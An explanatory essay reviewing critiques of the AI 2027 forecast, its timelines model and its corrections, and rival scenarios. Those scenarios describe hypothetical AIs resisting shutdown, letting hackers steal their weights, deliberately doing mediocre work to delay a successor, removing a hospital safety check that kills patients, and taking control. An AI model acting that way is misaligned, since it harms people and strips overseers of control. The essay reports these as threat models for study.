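Newman still disagreed substantially with the team, but the focus of his disagreement had changed. If a superhuman AI researcher has to be good at nearly everything, people must build it without its help, and he thought that might take longer than the team supposed. He also still found the enormous speed-ups hard to accept, though he acknowledged that his intuition might be wrong. His new cruxes were how fast AI improves at messy tasks, and whether such speed-ups are possible with roughly fixed supplies of chips, data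 and human experts.

A commenter tried to help Newman's intuition by describing a hypothetical AI company with only 300 employees, all mediocre and a hundred times slower than normal. The commenter argued that if this company would fall far behind OpenAI, the reverse situation should produce a huge lead. Newman found this helpful but still suspected that improving AI involves important activities other than thinking, coding and analysing data. As far as he knew, nobody had written a full list of them.

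Greenblatt himself didn't fully accept the team's figures. He thought its uplift estimates were too high and its human-only times somewhat too long. On balance, he expected a slower takeoff than the scenario's and saw a substantial chance of a much slower one.

### Many objections from someone who agrees

In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms goes through the scenario almost month by month and objects to far more of it than Newman did. The AI 2027 team condensed his objections into a list of eight. The right-hand column of the table shows the result of the story test for each.

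| Harms's objection | What changes if he is right |
|---|---|
| Several companies race closely, without one clear leader | Nobody has a lead to spend on caution, so the slowdown ending is in trouble |
| China isn't clearly falling behind and won't suddenly "wake up" | The race is closer and China has less need to steal the weights |
| The Trump administration won't follow a sane, predictable AI policy | The government scenes, and perhaps the vote on slowing down |
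| Companies will release models as advanced as Agent-3 | The public, investors and rivals know more about what is coming |
| Events may take slightly longer | Dates move by months |
| The public won't take AI seriously even after seeing very advanced models | Politicians feel less pressure to slow down |
| AI companies will be more popular | Politicians again feel less pressure |
| The story has too many humanoid robots | Little, provided that other machines can do the physical work |

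None of these removes self-improving AI or the loss of human control from the scenario, and Harms says so. He thought that loss was most likely in 2028 rather than late 2027, but wrote that "nitpicking at that scale hardly matters". He also doubted that China would have stolen OpenBrain's model by February 2027, but said this probably didn't matter much to the overall story, because signs that China was nationalising its AI companies would provoke a similar American reaction.

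The most serious objection is about a single leader. Harms expected rivals to stay close because researchers change jobs, talk at parties, publish results and sometimes spy. The team answered that when research is very fast, even a short lead becomes a large gap in ability. At an uplift of 25, a three-month lead equals more than six years of ordinary research. But the slowdown ending requires a company with enough of a lead to lose a few months, and Harms already thought that ending relied on "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He therefore disagrees substantively with half of what the team published, though the team also considered that half less likely.

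Newman called the team's work "extremely forthright and thorough", but his one main objection would have changed the story more than most of Harms's list. If takeoff lasted ten years, governments would have several elections in which to respond, and the events of late 2027 couldn't follow one another as they do in the scenario.

### Bets that came down to one question

When AI Futures Project published its reply to critics, it had confirmed two bets and was working through many other offers. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI wouldn't reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028, with Guillermo Rauch as judge. The scenario's timelines forecast, as Newman quotes it, gave medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033 for that milestone, and by the last two the team was more likely to lose the bet than win it.

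Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. If the new one is at least as accurate as of April 2028, Kulveit pays $800, and otherwise the team pays him $100. The team should want this bet if it gives its scenario a better chance than

100 / (100 + 800) ≈ 11 per cent

of matching the old one. Kokotajlo evidently did, but the colleague who wrote the reply thought the odds terrible and the $100 as good as lost. The judges will come from a list that includes Zvi Mowshowitz, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, Daniel Eth and the three leading AIs of the day.

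The team complained that most of the offers were about whether an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would happen in 2027 or 2028. Ten $100 bets on that question are effectively one $1,000 bet, and they don't test the rest of the scenario. The team asked instead for conditional bets, such as "if there is an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028, the government will take over the leading company". Both sides get their money back if the explosion doesn't happen, so even someone who thinks it very unlikely can bet on what would follow. The drawback, which Yudkowsky also ran into, is that some kinds of explosion would leave nobody alive to collect the winnings.

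The bets offered suggest where most sceptics disagreed with the scenario. They may also reflect which questions are easiest to bet on, since a date or a milestone is easier to judge than whether an AI's goals have drifted.

### When the authors decide what is central

Rauch and the panel can rule against the team on a bet, but nobody outside the team can overrule its verdict on a criticism. The team's verdict on titotal's criticism looked less secure after Lifland reconsidered it.

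Authors and critics may also disagree about whether a criticism has been answered. Philip, who hosts the YouTube channel AI Explained, argued that AI would take longer to get from good benchmark scores to useful work than the team expected. Lifland replied that the timelines forecast already included an estimate of that gap, which would make this a disagreement about a number. Philip answered that the forecast left out two of his four concerns and assumed a third would not be a problem. One concern was that specialist companies own data AI would need to excel in their fields, and will ration it because they know its value. If the model leaves out such an obstacle, changing its numbers won't settle the disagreement.

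The gap between mode and median makes it harder still to say what counts as disagreeing with the scenario. One of the authors, commenting on a sceptic's *My AI Predictions for 2027*, agreed with most of the predictions "in the median case", because AI 2027 had been roughly his 80th percentile for speed. He gave about a 20 per cent chance to events moving at least that fast. A critic who says superintelligence probably won't arrive in 2027 therefore agrees with him, and would have to dispute the 20 per cent to disagree. That is a fair reply from a forecaster, but it lets an author accept almost any complaint about speed without changing the story.

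Several of the team's answers to individual critics also relied on the same assumption, that takeoff would last about a year. The team assumed this when it said that a small lead would be decisive, that private demonstrations would satisfy investors, and that public hostility would come too late. If takeoff lasted ten years, as it might with a bottleneck like the one Newman described, the close rivals in Harms's objection would have time to catch up, and the investors in Leicht's would have time to lose patience. The team could then no longer treat either objection as a detail.

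## The dispute over AI 2027's timelines model

The computational physicist who writes as titotal earned his $500 from the AI 2027 team with a long post, published in June 2025, about the model behind the scenario's dates. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), released with the scenario, describes that model, which estimates when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder. To meet the definition, the company must be able to use 5 per cent of its computing power to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the best engineer. Newman had mostly disputed what happens after that point, whereas titotal disputed how the team estimated when it would be reached.

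### Two methods for one date

The time-horizon method extrapolates METR's measurements. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80 per cent time horizon of 15 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 but about every three and a half since 2024, and the method uses a doubling time of 4.5 months, with a range from 2.5 to 9. Jurkovic and Lifland each guessed what horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of working time, and Lifland's was ten years. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work, but he required a much longer horizon on METR's scale because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people it timed weren't the best available. The method adds about four months for making the AI cheap and fast, and subtracts about one because companies have better models than they release.

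The benchmarks-and-gaps method starts later, when AI matches the best human on RE-Bench, METR's set of engineering problems from AI research. From there, Lifland's median was 18 months until AI can reliably do well-specified coding projects that take a person several weeks. He then added time for six further obstacles:

- very large codebases (3 months)
- work without ready-made tests to show whether it is right (6)
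- several connected projects at once (1.4)
- the specialised skills of an AI company (1.7)
- cost and speed (6.9)
- anything he had forgotten (5.5)

These come to 24.5 months, and AI help with research shortens the whole journey. Lifland gave this method significantly more weight.

Most inputs are ranges. A computer draws a value from each range, calculates an arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of dates. With Lifland's inputs, the median was August 2027 by the time-horizon method and December 2028 by benchmarks and gaps. People could evidently accept the model and still reject these dates. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch, who also contributed to the forecast, put their own inputs into the benchmarks-and-gaps method and got 2032. Schwarz, in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, called the other authors' work excellent, but his FutureSearch group's overall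 median was 2033, five years later than Jurkovic's.

### A curve that reaches infinity

Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance that time horizons would keep doubling at a constant rate, 10 per cent that the doublings would slow down, and 45 per cent that they would speed up. He and Jurkovic called the last case "superexponential" and gave it a simple rule: each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, then n doublings take

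T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹T = T(1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T / 0.1. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Turning the formula round gives the time horizon after t months:

H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58).

The exponent is ln 2 / ln 0.9. The equation gives a horizon of about five working years after 36 months and more than nine million working years after 44 months. At 45 months the equation divides by zero, and after that it gives complex numbers.

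Lifland's threshold is ten working years of 2,000 hours each. That is 80,000 times the starting horizon of 15 minutes, or about 16.3 doublings. Jurkovic's threshold takes about 9.9 doublings. The table shows how many months each threshold would take to reach, before any allowance for AI speeding up research.

| Each doubling takes | To 1.5 working months | To 10 working years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 71 | 168 |
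| the same time | 45 | 73 |
| 5% less | 36 | 51 |
| 10% less | 29 | 37 |
| 15% less | 24 | 28 |

Going from a constant rate to a 10 per cent reduction brings Lifland's date forward by three years. The length of the first doubling also matters a great deal, since every figure in the table is proportional to it. The authors gave that length a range, but every superexponential run in the original version used a reduction of exactly 10 per cent.

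Two forecasters who both use the 10 per cent curve can also disagree greatly about what a superhuman coder must be able to do and still give similar dates. Lifland's threshold is about 83 times Jurkovic's. That difference adds more than two years to the forecast at a constant rate, but about eight months on the curve.

### The adjustment for AI doing research

The model then accounts for AI speeding up AI research. It attributes half of all progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, and AI help speeds up only the algorithmic half. With Lifland's median inputs, algorithmic progress is 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast when a superhuman coder arrives. In the published code, this factor grew exponentially between those values, so halfway along it was √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06. Overall progress at that point was (3.06 + 1) / 2 ≈ 2.03 times as fast as it would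 have been without AI help.

If nothing else slows progress, this adjustment shortens the table's 73 months to about 38 and its 37 months to about 19. So even the runs labelled "exponential" accelerate. They leave out only the extra assumption that long horizons are easier to double than short ones.

### Titotal's case against the structure

Titotal's most serious objections were to the model's structure, especially the 10 per cent rule. The date at which the curve becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and the size of the reduction, not on how capable AI is today or how capable it has to become. A Reddit user called mambo-12345 tested this by starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. That requires 36 extra doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a constant rate but delay Lifland's threshold by only eight months on the 10 per cent curve.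 The most likely arrival date in the test was still the middle of 2026, but the median moved to 2035 because about half the runs didn't use the curve.

An equation that eventually breaks down may still work for a few years, as titotal acknowledged. But he thought such an odd curve needed strong evidence and shouldn't get 40 per cent or more of the probability.

He also applied the model's adjustment for AI's effect on research speed to past years. The factor fell below 1 in earlier years, which would mean AI had once slowed research down, and the model implied that progress had become 66 per cent faster since 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools was 3 to 30 per cent. Setting the present factor to 1.1 hadn't kept the model consistent with that estimate, because the equation also determined the factor for earlier years.

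He objected that the RE-Bench step added nothing to the benchmarks-and-gaps method. The authors had METR's data for the present, but they started this calculation at a future date, so they had to guess the time horizon, the doubling time and the amount of AI help at that point. He thought a more complicated model needs more justification, and that this one had received less.

### Missing uncertainty and thin evidence

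Titotal thought it "crazy" that the model had no range around the 10 per cent. The model also used a starting horizon of exactly 15 minutes, though METR reports a margin of error. The team replied that uncertainty about the starting horizon would make little difference. This is probably right, because halving or doubling it adds or removes only one doubling out of sixteen.

There was also little evidence for the curve's shape. METR had about eleven data points. Titotal fitted two different accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters, and the fits were hard to tell apart. Yet by 2030 one curve gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. He then drew six curves, each with a rationale for which data points to trust. They gave dates for a superhuman coder ranging from 2026 to the mid-2030s, except for one that levelled off and never reached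 that point.

The authors had cited the recent speed-up in METR's data, which everyone agreed was weak evidence, and had also given arguments for why longer horizons should come more easily. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them. Titotal pointed out that this counts against a speed-up, because shrinking delays make progress look faster than it was when measured by release dates. If a company finishes two models a year apart, but releases the first after seven months and the second after one, the releases are only six months apart. The authors withdrew the argument.

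They also thought that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes less new skill than going from one day to two. Under the 10 per cent rule, doubling from a month takes about 64 per cent as long as doubling from a day. Titotal doubted that the later doubling takes less new skill. He argued that an amateur can do a week's coding by following tutorials, but a year-long project needs someone with years of experience, and AI has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

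### Where the write-up and the code differed

The write-up presented a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, which predicted that AI would match the best human sometime in 2026. Titotal found in the code that the simulation never used this curve. Lifland and Jurkovic had each entered their own range of dates instead, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Titotal at first said the write-up had left out those ranges, but retracted the claim after finding them there. The authors agreed that they should have explained more clearly that the fitted curve had only informed their guesses.

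The team had also published a graph of rising time horizons that didn't come from the model. According to its caption, each doubling took 15 per cent less time than the one before, instead of 10 per cent. The graph also left out the two earliest AI systems and showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at twice its measured horizon. Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander had posted later versions with new METR results, which they presented as weak support for their forecast.

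In the *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which gives the team's views as of December 2025, the team apologised for the graph and reported another bug in the code that drew it. But they thought titotal had exaggerated the graph's importance. Its curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the real model, so the new results would have looked even more impressive compared with the model. This fairly answers the charge that the graph made them look better, but readers who took it for the model's output were still misled about what the evidence was testing.

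### What the authors defended

The team accepted much of this, but not the criticism of superexponential growth. By late 2025 they thought they should have given it a probability above 45 per cent. Their main argument relies on METR's definition of a task's length as the time a person needs to do it. By that definition, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, even if it still can't solve some problems. If developers can build such an AI with finite computing power and ingenuity, the time horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential.

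They also argued that long tasks depend on a few general skills, such as planning, breaking a job into steps and noticing mistakes. An AI that gets better at these skills improves at many long tasks at once, while short tasks depend more on separate pieces of knowledge.

If the argument about infinite horizons is right, the curve must bend eventually, but perhaps not soon enough to matter. Suppose each doubling takes 4.5 months until the horizon reaches one working month, and each one after that is 10 per cent shorter than the last. Lifland's threshold is then 65 months away instead of 37. The *Response* concedes that growth could stay close to exponential until AI nears that threshold, though the team thinks a gradual bend is more likely.

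Lifland also estimated how much easier the later doublings should be, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. His estimates were equivalent to a reduction of about 7 per cent per doubling between hours and weeks, and 30 per cent between weeks and years. If the reduction changes from 7 to 30 per cent at one working month, his threshold is about 39 months away, very close to the original curve's 37. The original curve may therefore have been a reasonable stand-in for what he believed. But he called the estimates rough intuitions and didn't consider them strong evidence.

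Titotal had also pointed out, in his reply to the team's first comments, that with the original settings AI would go from tasks that take a person a thousand working years to tasks that take ten thousand in about five weeks. He asked what could cause this, since neither computing power nor data would grow much in that time. Even an AI thirty times as fast as a person would need 33 years to carry out one thousand-year task. The argument about general skills is a partial answer, because an AI that has mastered planning might not find the longer task much harder, but it doesn't explain why the improvement should follow this particular schedule.

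The authors had a better answer to the nanosecond test. They think the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. At 15 nanoseconds, the 10 per cent rule would then make the first doubling last about 16 years, and AI would take some 160 years to reach a 15-minute horizon. This removes the absurdity, but it also means the starting horizon and the first doubling time can't be set independently, although the original code let users do so.

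Titotal's backward run led the team to an outright mistake. Lifland had meant only the gain from AI help to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5, with 1 added afterwards. Halfway along, the factor should have been

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87,

not 3.06. This version never falls below 1, and it agrees much better with the team's estimates of how much AI helped in the past. With the correct formula, the 73 months of progress take about 48 calendar months instead of 38. Titotal had described a badly chosen equation, and the authors described a bug, but in either case the published dates were too early.

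### A verdict that changed with the median

In their first reply to titotal, in June, Lifland and Kokotajlo defended the core conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were "a serious possibility". Lifland later crossed out their other claim, about the median.

Lifland had already made the largest revision in May, before that reply, through a series of changes. Lifland and Jurkovic say another critic, Peter Johnson, suggested or inspired these changes. The most important change accounted better for diminishing returns by assuming that each equal step of progress requires a doubling of all the research done so far. This delayed the time-horizon median by 13 months. Making superexponential growth less likely at short horizons and more likely at long ones added five months. Putting a range around the 10 per cent added only one month, because it produces both earlier and later dates and so mostly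 widens the forecast. Titotal was therefore right that the 10 per cent reduction has a large effect on the date, but leaving out the uncertainty around it had hardly moved the median.

| Version, with Lifland's inputs | Time-horizon median | Benchmarks-and-gaps median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| May 2025 update | February 2029 | March 2030 |
| With all the corrections, December 2025 | November 2029 | – |

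The last row includes every correction the team accepted from titotal and Johnson, plus a few small fixes of its own. Fixing the bug in the adjustment for AI research alone moved the median by nine months. Together, the changes moved the median 27 months later and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 per cent to about 30 per cent.

That is a big change by the headline test. The expected wait from April 2025 almost doubled, from 28 months to 55. The odds of arrival by the end of 2027 fell by a factor of about 2.9. The Future Fund would have required a smaller drop for a $500,000 prize when it asked for arguments against AGI by 2043, while Titotal and Johnson received $500 each.

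The authors nevertheless had grounds for saying that their core conclusion survived, because 30 per cent is a serious possibility. But the conclusion is so modest that a critic could disprove the model's most disputed assumption, that doublings naturally get easier, without overturning it. In their first reply, the authors estimated that someone who was very confident that doublings don't naturally get easier, but accepted the rest of the model, should still give superhuman coders more than a 10 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

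The story test also favoured the authors, at least for a while. After the May update, 2027 was still the most likely single year by the time-horizon method and about level with 2028 by the other method. A scenario based on the most likely year could therefore keep its date even though the median moved by well over a year. The team has since replaced the model.

### Whether the model was "bad"

Titotal had called the models bad in the title of his post. The *Response* disputes this partly by pointing out that the authors had expected errors and so had offered to pay people for finding them. They also considered large corrections normal in such a young field. Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff, which influenced theirs, had mistakes in some key inputs that put its median for transformative AI around 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo recalled finding a forecast that running such an AI would take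 eight to ten orders of magnitude more computing power than running GPT-4, which he thought was far too high.

These comparisons show that other people's models have been worse, but commenters on the first reply pointed out that readers also need to know whether this one is good enough to trust. One said the technical details seemed to be adjustable numbers chosen to fit the authors' intuitions, which is different evidence from a trend that independently leads to the same date. Lifland agreed that so many free inputs were a reason to distrust the forecast, but said the modelling had changed his views as well as reflecting them, and was a significant reason Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. In December the team added a disclaimer to the write-up, saying that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

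In *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that the model contained too little uncertainty, that the argument from release dates was backwards, and that the adjustment for AI research needed reworking. He thought the nanosecond test had exposed a real fault, since nobody would give superhuman coders a 5.8 per cent chance of arriving in 2025 if AI's time horizon were still 15 nanoseconds. But the forecasters meant the model to start only from the present, and he saw no reason why a curve describing future acceleration should fit the distant past.

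He held that modellers have to justify a choice only if it affects the result. He therefore dismissed a dispute over the highest possible RE-Bench score, which hardly matters as long as it is well above the best human's. He worried more than titotal did about the thresholds. Lifland and Jurkovic differed by a factor of about 80 on the horizon needed in one method, yet chose the same median for the intermediate target in the other.

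Mowshowitz concluded that none of the criticisms challenged the fundamental findings, "only the price", by which he meant the date. He still thought the date mattered, since 2028 is very different from 2029, and 2035 is different again. He expected a slower pace than the authors did, but thought the most likely story still looked very much like theirs. His view is reasonable for someone who already accepts that AI will speed up AI research, but less convincing for a reader who was relying on the model for evidence that any of this would happen soon.

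### Whether to act on a flawed model

Titotal most strongly criticized people who "take shoddy toy models seriously" and base life decisions on them, which he said he had seen happen with AI 2027. As a physicist, he expects a model to have a strong theoretical justification or a good record of matching data before anyone relies on it. He refused to offer a rival forecast because he thought it would only add false confidence. He recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and warned against choices that would do great harm if the forecast was wrong.

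Lifland replied that nobody can avoid making such forecasts. For example, law school costs a lot now and pays off over a career, so it makes less sense if AGI is close. A student who ignores AGI as too speculative is in effect assuming it is far away, and one who avoids all expensive commitments is assuming it may be near. Lifland thinks a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. He also asked what extreme uncertainty means in practice, since someone who thinks AGI is equally likely in each of the next thousand years should plan very differently from someone who gives some weight to the short timelines common at AI companies.

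A numerical version of his example supports both sides. Suppose a student considering a programming degree would lose as much by taking it if superhuman coders arrive before 2028 as she would gain if they don't. She should enrol if the chance of their arriving by then is below 50 per cent. The original time-horizon model gave about 55 per cent and the corrected one about 30, so the errors would have changed her decision. As titotal feared, a number that looked more solid than it was would have misled her. But because the authors had published the number and the code, other people could find the mistakes, which they couldn't have done with a private hunch. The authors also never advised anyone to use this method alone, and Lifland's overall median was already 2030.

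Commenters on the critique disagreed about whether a bad model is better than none. One cited a well-known economics paper that politicians used to justify austerity before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. Another suggested using many models, including some in which progress stalls, and giving AI 2027's model very little weight. Others thought most people were doing too little about AI, and that saving less or putting off having children for a few years was a tolerable hedge. Mowshowitz argued that people have to decide one way or another, and that waiting for forecasts to meet the standards of physics would mean ignoring useful information.

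Titotal's advice is most useful when some plan works reasonably well whether AI comes early or late. For example, the student might choose a shorter course, or one that teaches skills besides coding. If early and late arrival call for opposite plans, she needs at least a rough probability, which titotal didn't give.

Some disagreements about the date lay outside the model. One reader of the *Response*, who works on AI safety, thought superintelligence would more likely than not need another breakthrough in the basic technology. Correcting the doubling times wouldn't address that objection, because the model extrapolates from existing systems. Titotal mentioned near the end of his critique that he was confident AI couldn't take off through better software alone. AI 2027 relies on roughly that mechanism, so he would probably have rejected the scenario even if he had found no errors in the code.

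## Rival stories that change the cause or the failure

Titotal criticised AI 2027's dates without offering any of his own. Other people wrote different stories, as AI Futures Project had hoped. It names three that would have qualified for its bounty: *AI and Leviathan*, *A History of The Future* and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*. All three came out before AI 2027, so a story evidently doesn't have to respond to AI 2027 to qualify. Astral Codex Ten credits two of the writers, Josh C and L Rudolf L, with producing concrete scenarios first, though it considers AI 2027 more detailed and better supported.

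Stories that do respond to AI 2027 are easier to compare with it, because each keeps part of the original and changes the rest. *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* (Yitz, 2025), published within days of AI 2027, describes a world that runs short of chips. Gatlen accepted most of its predictions about technology but doubted that AIs would trust each other. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Steven Veld, AI Futures Project, January 2026) adds rival American companies and an AI that fights back. The table below also includes two older stories from Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), because things go wrong in them for different reasons.

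| Story | Date of the key capability | What drives or stops progress | Who holds power | How it ends | Assumption of AI 2027 it drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race ending | Superhuman coder by April 2027 | AI doing AI research | One American and one Chinese company, then their AIs | AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030 | – |
| Yitz | No superhuman AI this decade | A chip shortage stops progress | Two governments and their leading companies | Progress stalls, with some hope of a treaty | Nothing disrupts the supply of chips |
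| Veld, for AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher in September 2027 | AI doing AI research | Three American companies, one Chinese company and several AIs | Humanity keeps Earth and a quarter of space | One American company leads, and a misaligned AI accepts shutdown |
| Gatlen | Perhaps one to three years later than in AI 2027 | AI doing AI research, and sometimes holding back | Several American companies | Left open | AIs trust their successors and each other |
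| "Whimper", in *What failure looks like* | None given | Ordinary use of AI across the economy | Many AIs | People slowly lose influence | Some AI plans to take over |
| "Bang", in *What failure looks like* | None given | Ordinary use of AI across the economy | Many AIs that seek influence | A sudden breakdown that people can't reverse | One or two AIs take control |

### A crash, a war and no chips

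Yitz keeps most of AI 2027's technical assumptions and changes the politics. A trade war in 2025 turns into a depression that ruins most AI companies. Late in 2026 China invades Taiwan, and engineers at TSMC, the world's largest chipmaker, destroy their factory to keep China from taking it. Replacing it will take more than four years. With chips scarce and the American public hostile to AI, the president limits the share of chips that OpenBrain may use.

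By the end of 2027, progress has almost stopped. Researchers believe they could still make AI about a hundred times more efficient, but the cost of computing only halves that year. At that rate, a hundredfold gain would take about 6.6 years (log₂ 100).

AI Futures Project replied that this could happen, and that shocks like these were part of the reason its median was later than its mode. Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30 per cent chance. A story made of the likeliest events leaves all three out, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one is

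1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66,

or 66 per cent. All three happen, as in Yitz's story, with a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent.

Possible delays can make the median arrival year later than the mode. Suppose superhuman AI would arrive in 2027 if nothing went wrong, but a crash would delay it by one year, unrest by two and a war by four, with the delays added together if more than one happened. The most likely year is still 2027, with a 34 per cent chance, because avoiding all three events is more likely than any particular combination of them. But the probability of arrival reaches only 49 per cent by the end of 2028 and 64 per cent by the end of 2029, so the median is 2029.

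The result depends on the shocks causing different delays. If each delayed AI by two years, 2029 would be the mode as well as the median, because there is a 44 per cent chance of exactly one shock. The result also depends on the shocks being independent, which they aren't in Yitz's story. There, the trade war causes the crash and cuts America's imports from Taiwan, which makes American politicians care less about defending the island. In the extreme case, where all three shocks happen or none do, the chance of any shock is only 30 per cent, so the median would be 2027 again.

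One of Yitz's changes is technical rather than political. The Chinese company's best model is somewhat better than its best human researcher, and the company can run thousands of copies. But the copies think so much alike that they are worth only about ten very fast colleagues, and they make research three times faster. AI 2027 expected research to be 25 times faster by the time AI had surpassed the best human researchers. At that speed, better algorithms might keep AI improving quickly despite the chip shortage. If Yitz is right about the copies, takeoff could stay slow even after the new chip factories open.

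A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, described how progress could stall without any shock. If companies had no reliable AI agents by 2027, they would have little room left to scale up, because a single training system would already cost about $100 billion. That would be a much deeper disagreement with AI 2027 than Yitz's story of a war over Taiwan, because the scenario's mechanism itself would have failed, whereas in Yitz's story it mostly lacks chips.

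### Three companies and an AI that fights back

Veld wrote his scenario at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. On the MATS website, *AI Futures Project* invites applicants to write scenarios that branch off AI 2027 when "important variables" change. Veld changed two variables by giving OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind it and having OpenBrain's misaligned AI, Agent-4, resist being switched off. He kept the date at 2027 so that readers could see the effect of these changes. He thinks many of the same events would follow in 2030 or 2035, because they depend more on how fast takeoff is than on when it starts.

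The three companies rush to sell their AIs because they need money for more computing power. At one hospital, an AI updating the software that dispenses drugs removes a safety check despite knowing the risk, and four patients die. Public anger leads to closer federal oversight. When evidence emerges that Agent-4 has its own goals, the government has Agent-4 and Elara-3, a rival company's model, examine each other. The results are ambiguous, but the president orders Agent-4 to be shut down.

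Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and has formed an alliance with China's leading AI. It then spreads over the internet and offers help to governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen accept. By December the two misaligned AIs control weapons in several countries, but they estimate that a takeover has only a 10 per cent chance of success. They settle with Elara-3, an AI that is aligned with its makers. Humanity keeps Earth and a quarter of space, and the two misaligned AIs divide the rest.

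Having more companies makes both aligned and misaligned AIs more likely. If each company has an independent 30 per cent chance of building an aligned AI, going from one company to three raises the chance of at least one aligned AI from 30 to 66 per cent, and of at least one misaligned AI from 70 to 97 per cent. The outcome then depends largely on whether an aligned AI can restrain the others. Veld thinks an aligned AI has the advantage of people's help and doesn't need to lie about its goals, while a misaligned one has the advantage of being able to break laws, cause harm and act without asking permission.

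The outcome also depends on an assumption that Veld lists as minor, that alignment is slightly easier than in AI 2027. He made this change partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. If Elara-3 had also been misaligned, three AIs would have negotiated how to divide up the universe with nobody representing humanity. The happier ending is therefore weak evidence that competition between companies makes the world safer.

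A commenter disputed another link in the story, the public reaction to the hospital deaths. The commenter argued that people soon forget terrorist attacks that kill more, and that AI might have to kill about 10,000 people by accident to produce such a reaction. Without that reaction, Veld's government would be much less prepared to deal with Agent-4.

Kokotajlo defended AI 2027's version of the shutdown in 2025, when Wei Dai asked why Agent-4 didn't fight back. He later admitted, in his comments on Veld's scenario, that it was a flaw that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". The team had treated the objection as one it could accommodate, but it became half the reason for writing a new scenario. By the team's own story test, the objection was substantive for the slowdown ending, though it doesn't affect the race ending.

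Veld was surprised that his ending so closely resembled the slowdown ending, since the middle of his story was so different. Both endings rely on a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce a treaty. He had tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it served many nations' interests, but ran into problems with both. He couldn't tell whether the similarity reflected something real or his own lack of imagination. He also thought the deal could plausibly collapse into a world war, and let it hold largely because that was easier to model.

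### AIs that don't trust each other

Veld's ending requires AIs with different goals to make a deal and keep it. AI 2027's race ending, in which the American and Chinese AIs build a joint successor, requires the same. Gatlen doubts that such AIs could do this.

The trouble starts earlier, when Agent-4 has to build a more powerful successor, Agent-5, and hand control to it. Agent-4 then has the same problem with Agent-5 that people had with Agent-4. Gatlen gives only a 7.4 per cent chance that it could align Agent-5 well enough in the month the story allows, and a 21.3 per cent chance that it would believe it had. If it didn't believe so, Gatlen gives a 58.2 per cent chance that it would delay its successor by at least three months, perhaps by deliberately doing mediocre work. The overall chance of such a delay is

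(1 − 0.213) × 0.582 ≈ 0.46.

These figures are intuitions, although they are given to decimal places. Still, a roughly 50% chance of losing three months would matter in a scenario where China is only a few months behind and people are already looking for signs of sabotage.

Gatlen also thinks a deal between the American and Chinese AIs would be hard to carry out because the weaker AI couldn't check whether the stronger one was cheating when it built their successor. Combining their goals might also be impractical, and Gatlen gives a 90.1 per cent chance that extracting and transplanting Agent-5's values would take it more than a year.

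The two AIs might draw lots instead. In Gatlen's example, a fight has a 50 per cent chance of destroying both AIs, a 40 per cent chance of Agent-5 winning and a 10 per cent chance of the Chinese AI winning. A lottery that gave Agent-5 an 80 per cent chance of surviving and the Chinese AI a 20 per cent chance would double each AI's chance of surviving. But the loser would have to let itself be deleted, and nobody would be strong enough to force it to.

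Veld's AIs handle trust in two ways. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally first run so many interdependent copies inside the same company that neither can seize power alone. Later, all three AIs design Consensus-1 to enforce their bargain. But designing an AI that reliably does what several parties want is an alignment problem, and Gatlen's doubts about Agent-5 apply here too. Even the three AIs aren't entirely confident that they have succeeded.

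If Gatlen is right, the joint takeover in the race ending and the settlement in Veld's ending both fail for the same reason. That wouldn't necessarily make people safer. They might gain time while the AIs held back or fought, but they could also be caught in the fighting.

### A whimper or a bang

Most of these stories depend on an AI that plans against people. In 2019 Christiano argued that AI catastrophe would probably not look like the familiar image of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone, and he described two alternatives.

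In the one he calls "going out with a whimper", people use AI to pursue whatever they can measure. For example, a police force might train AI to reduce reported crime when people want less actual crime. Each system does roughly what its makers trained it to do, and no AI needs to plot anything. But as AI gets better at achieving measurable goals, those goals shape more of the world and people's real wishes shape less of it, so humanity may lose control gradually rather than on any particular day.

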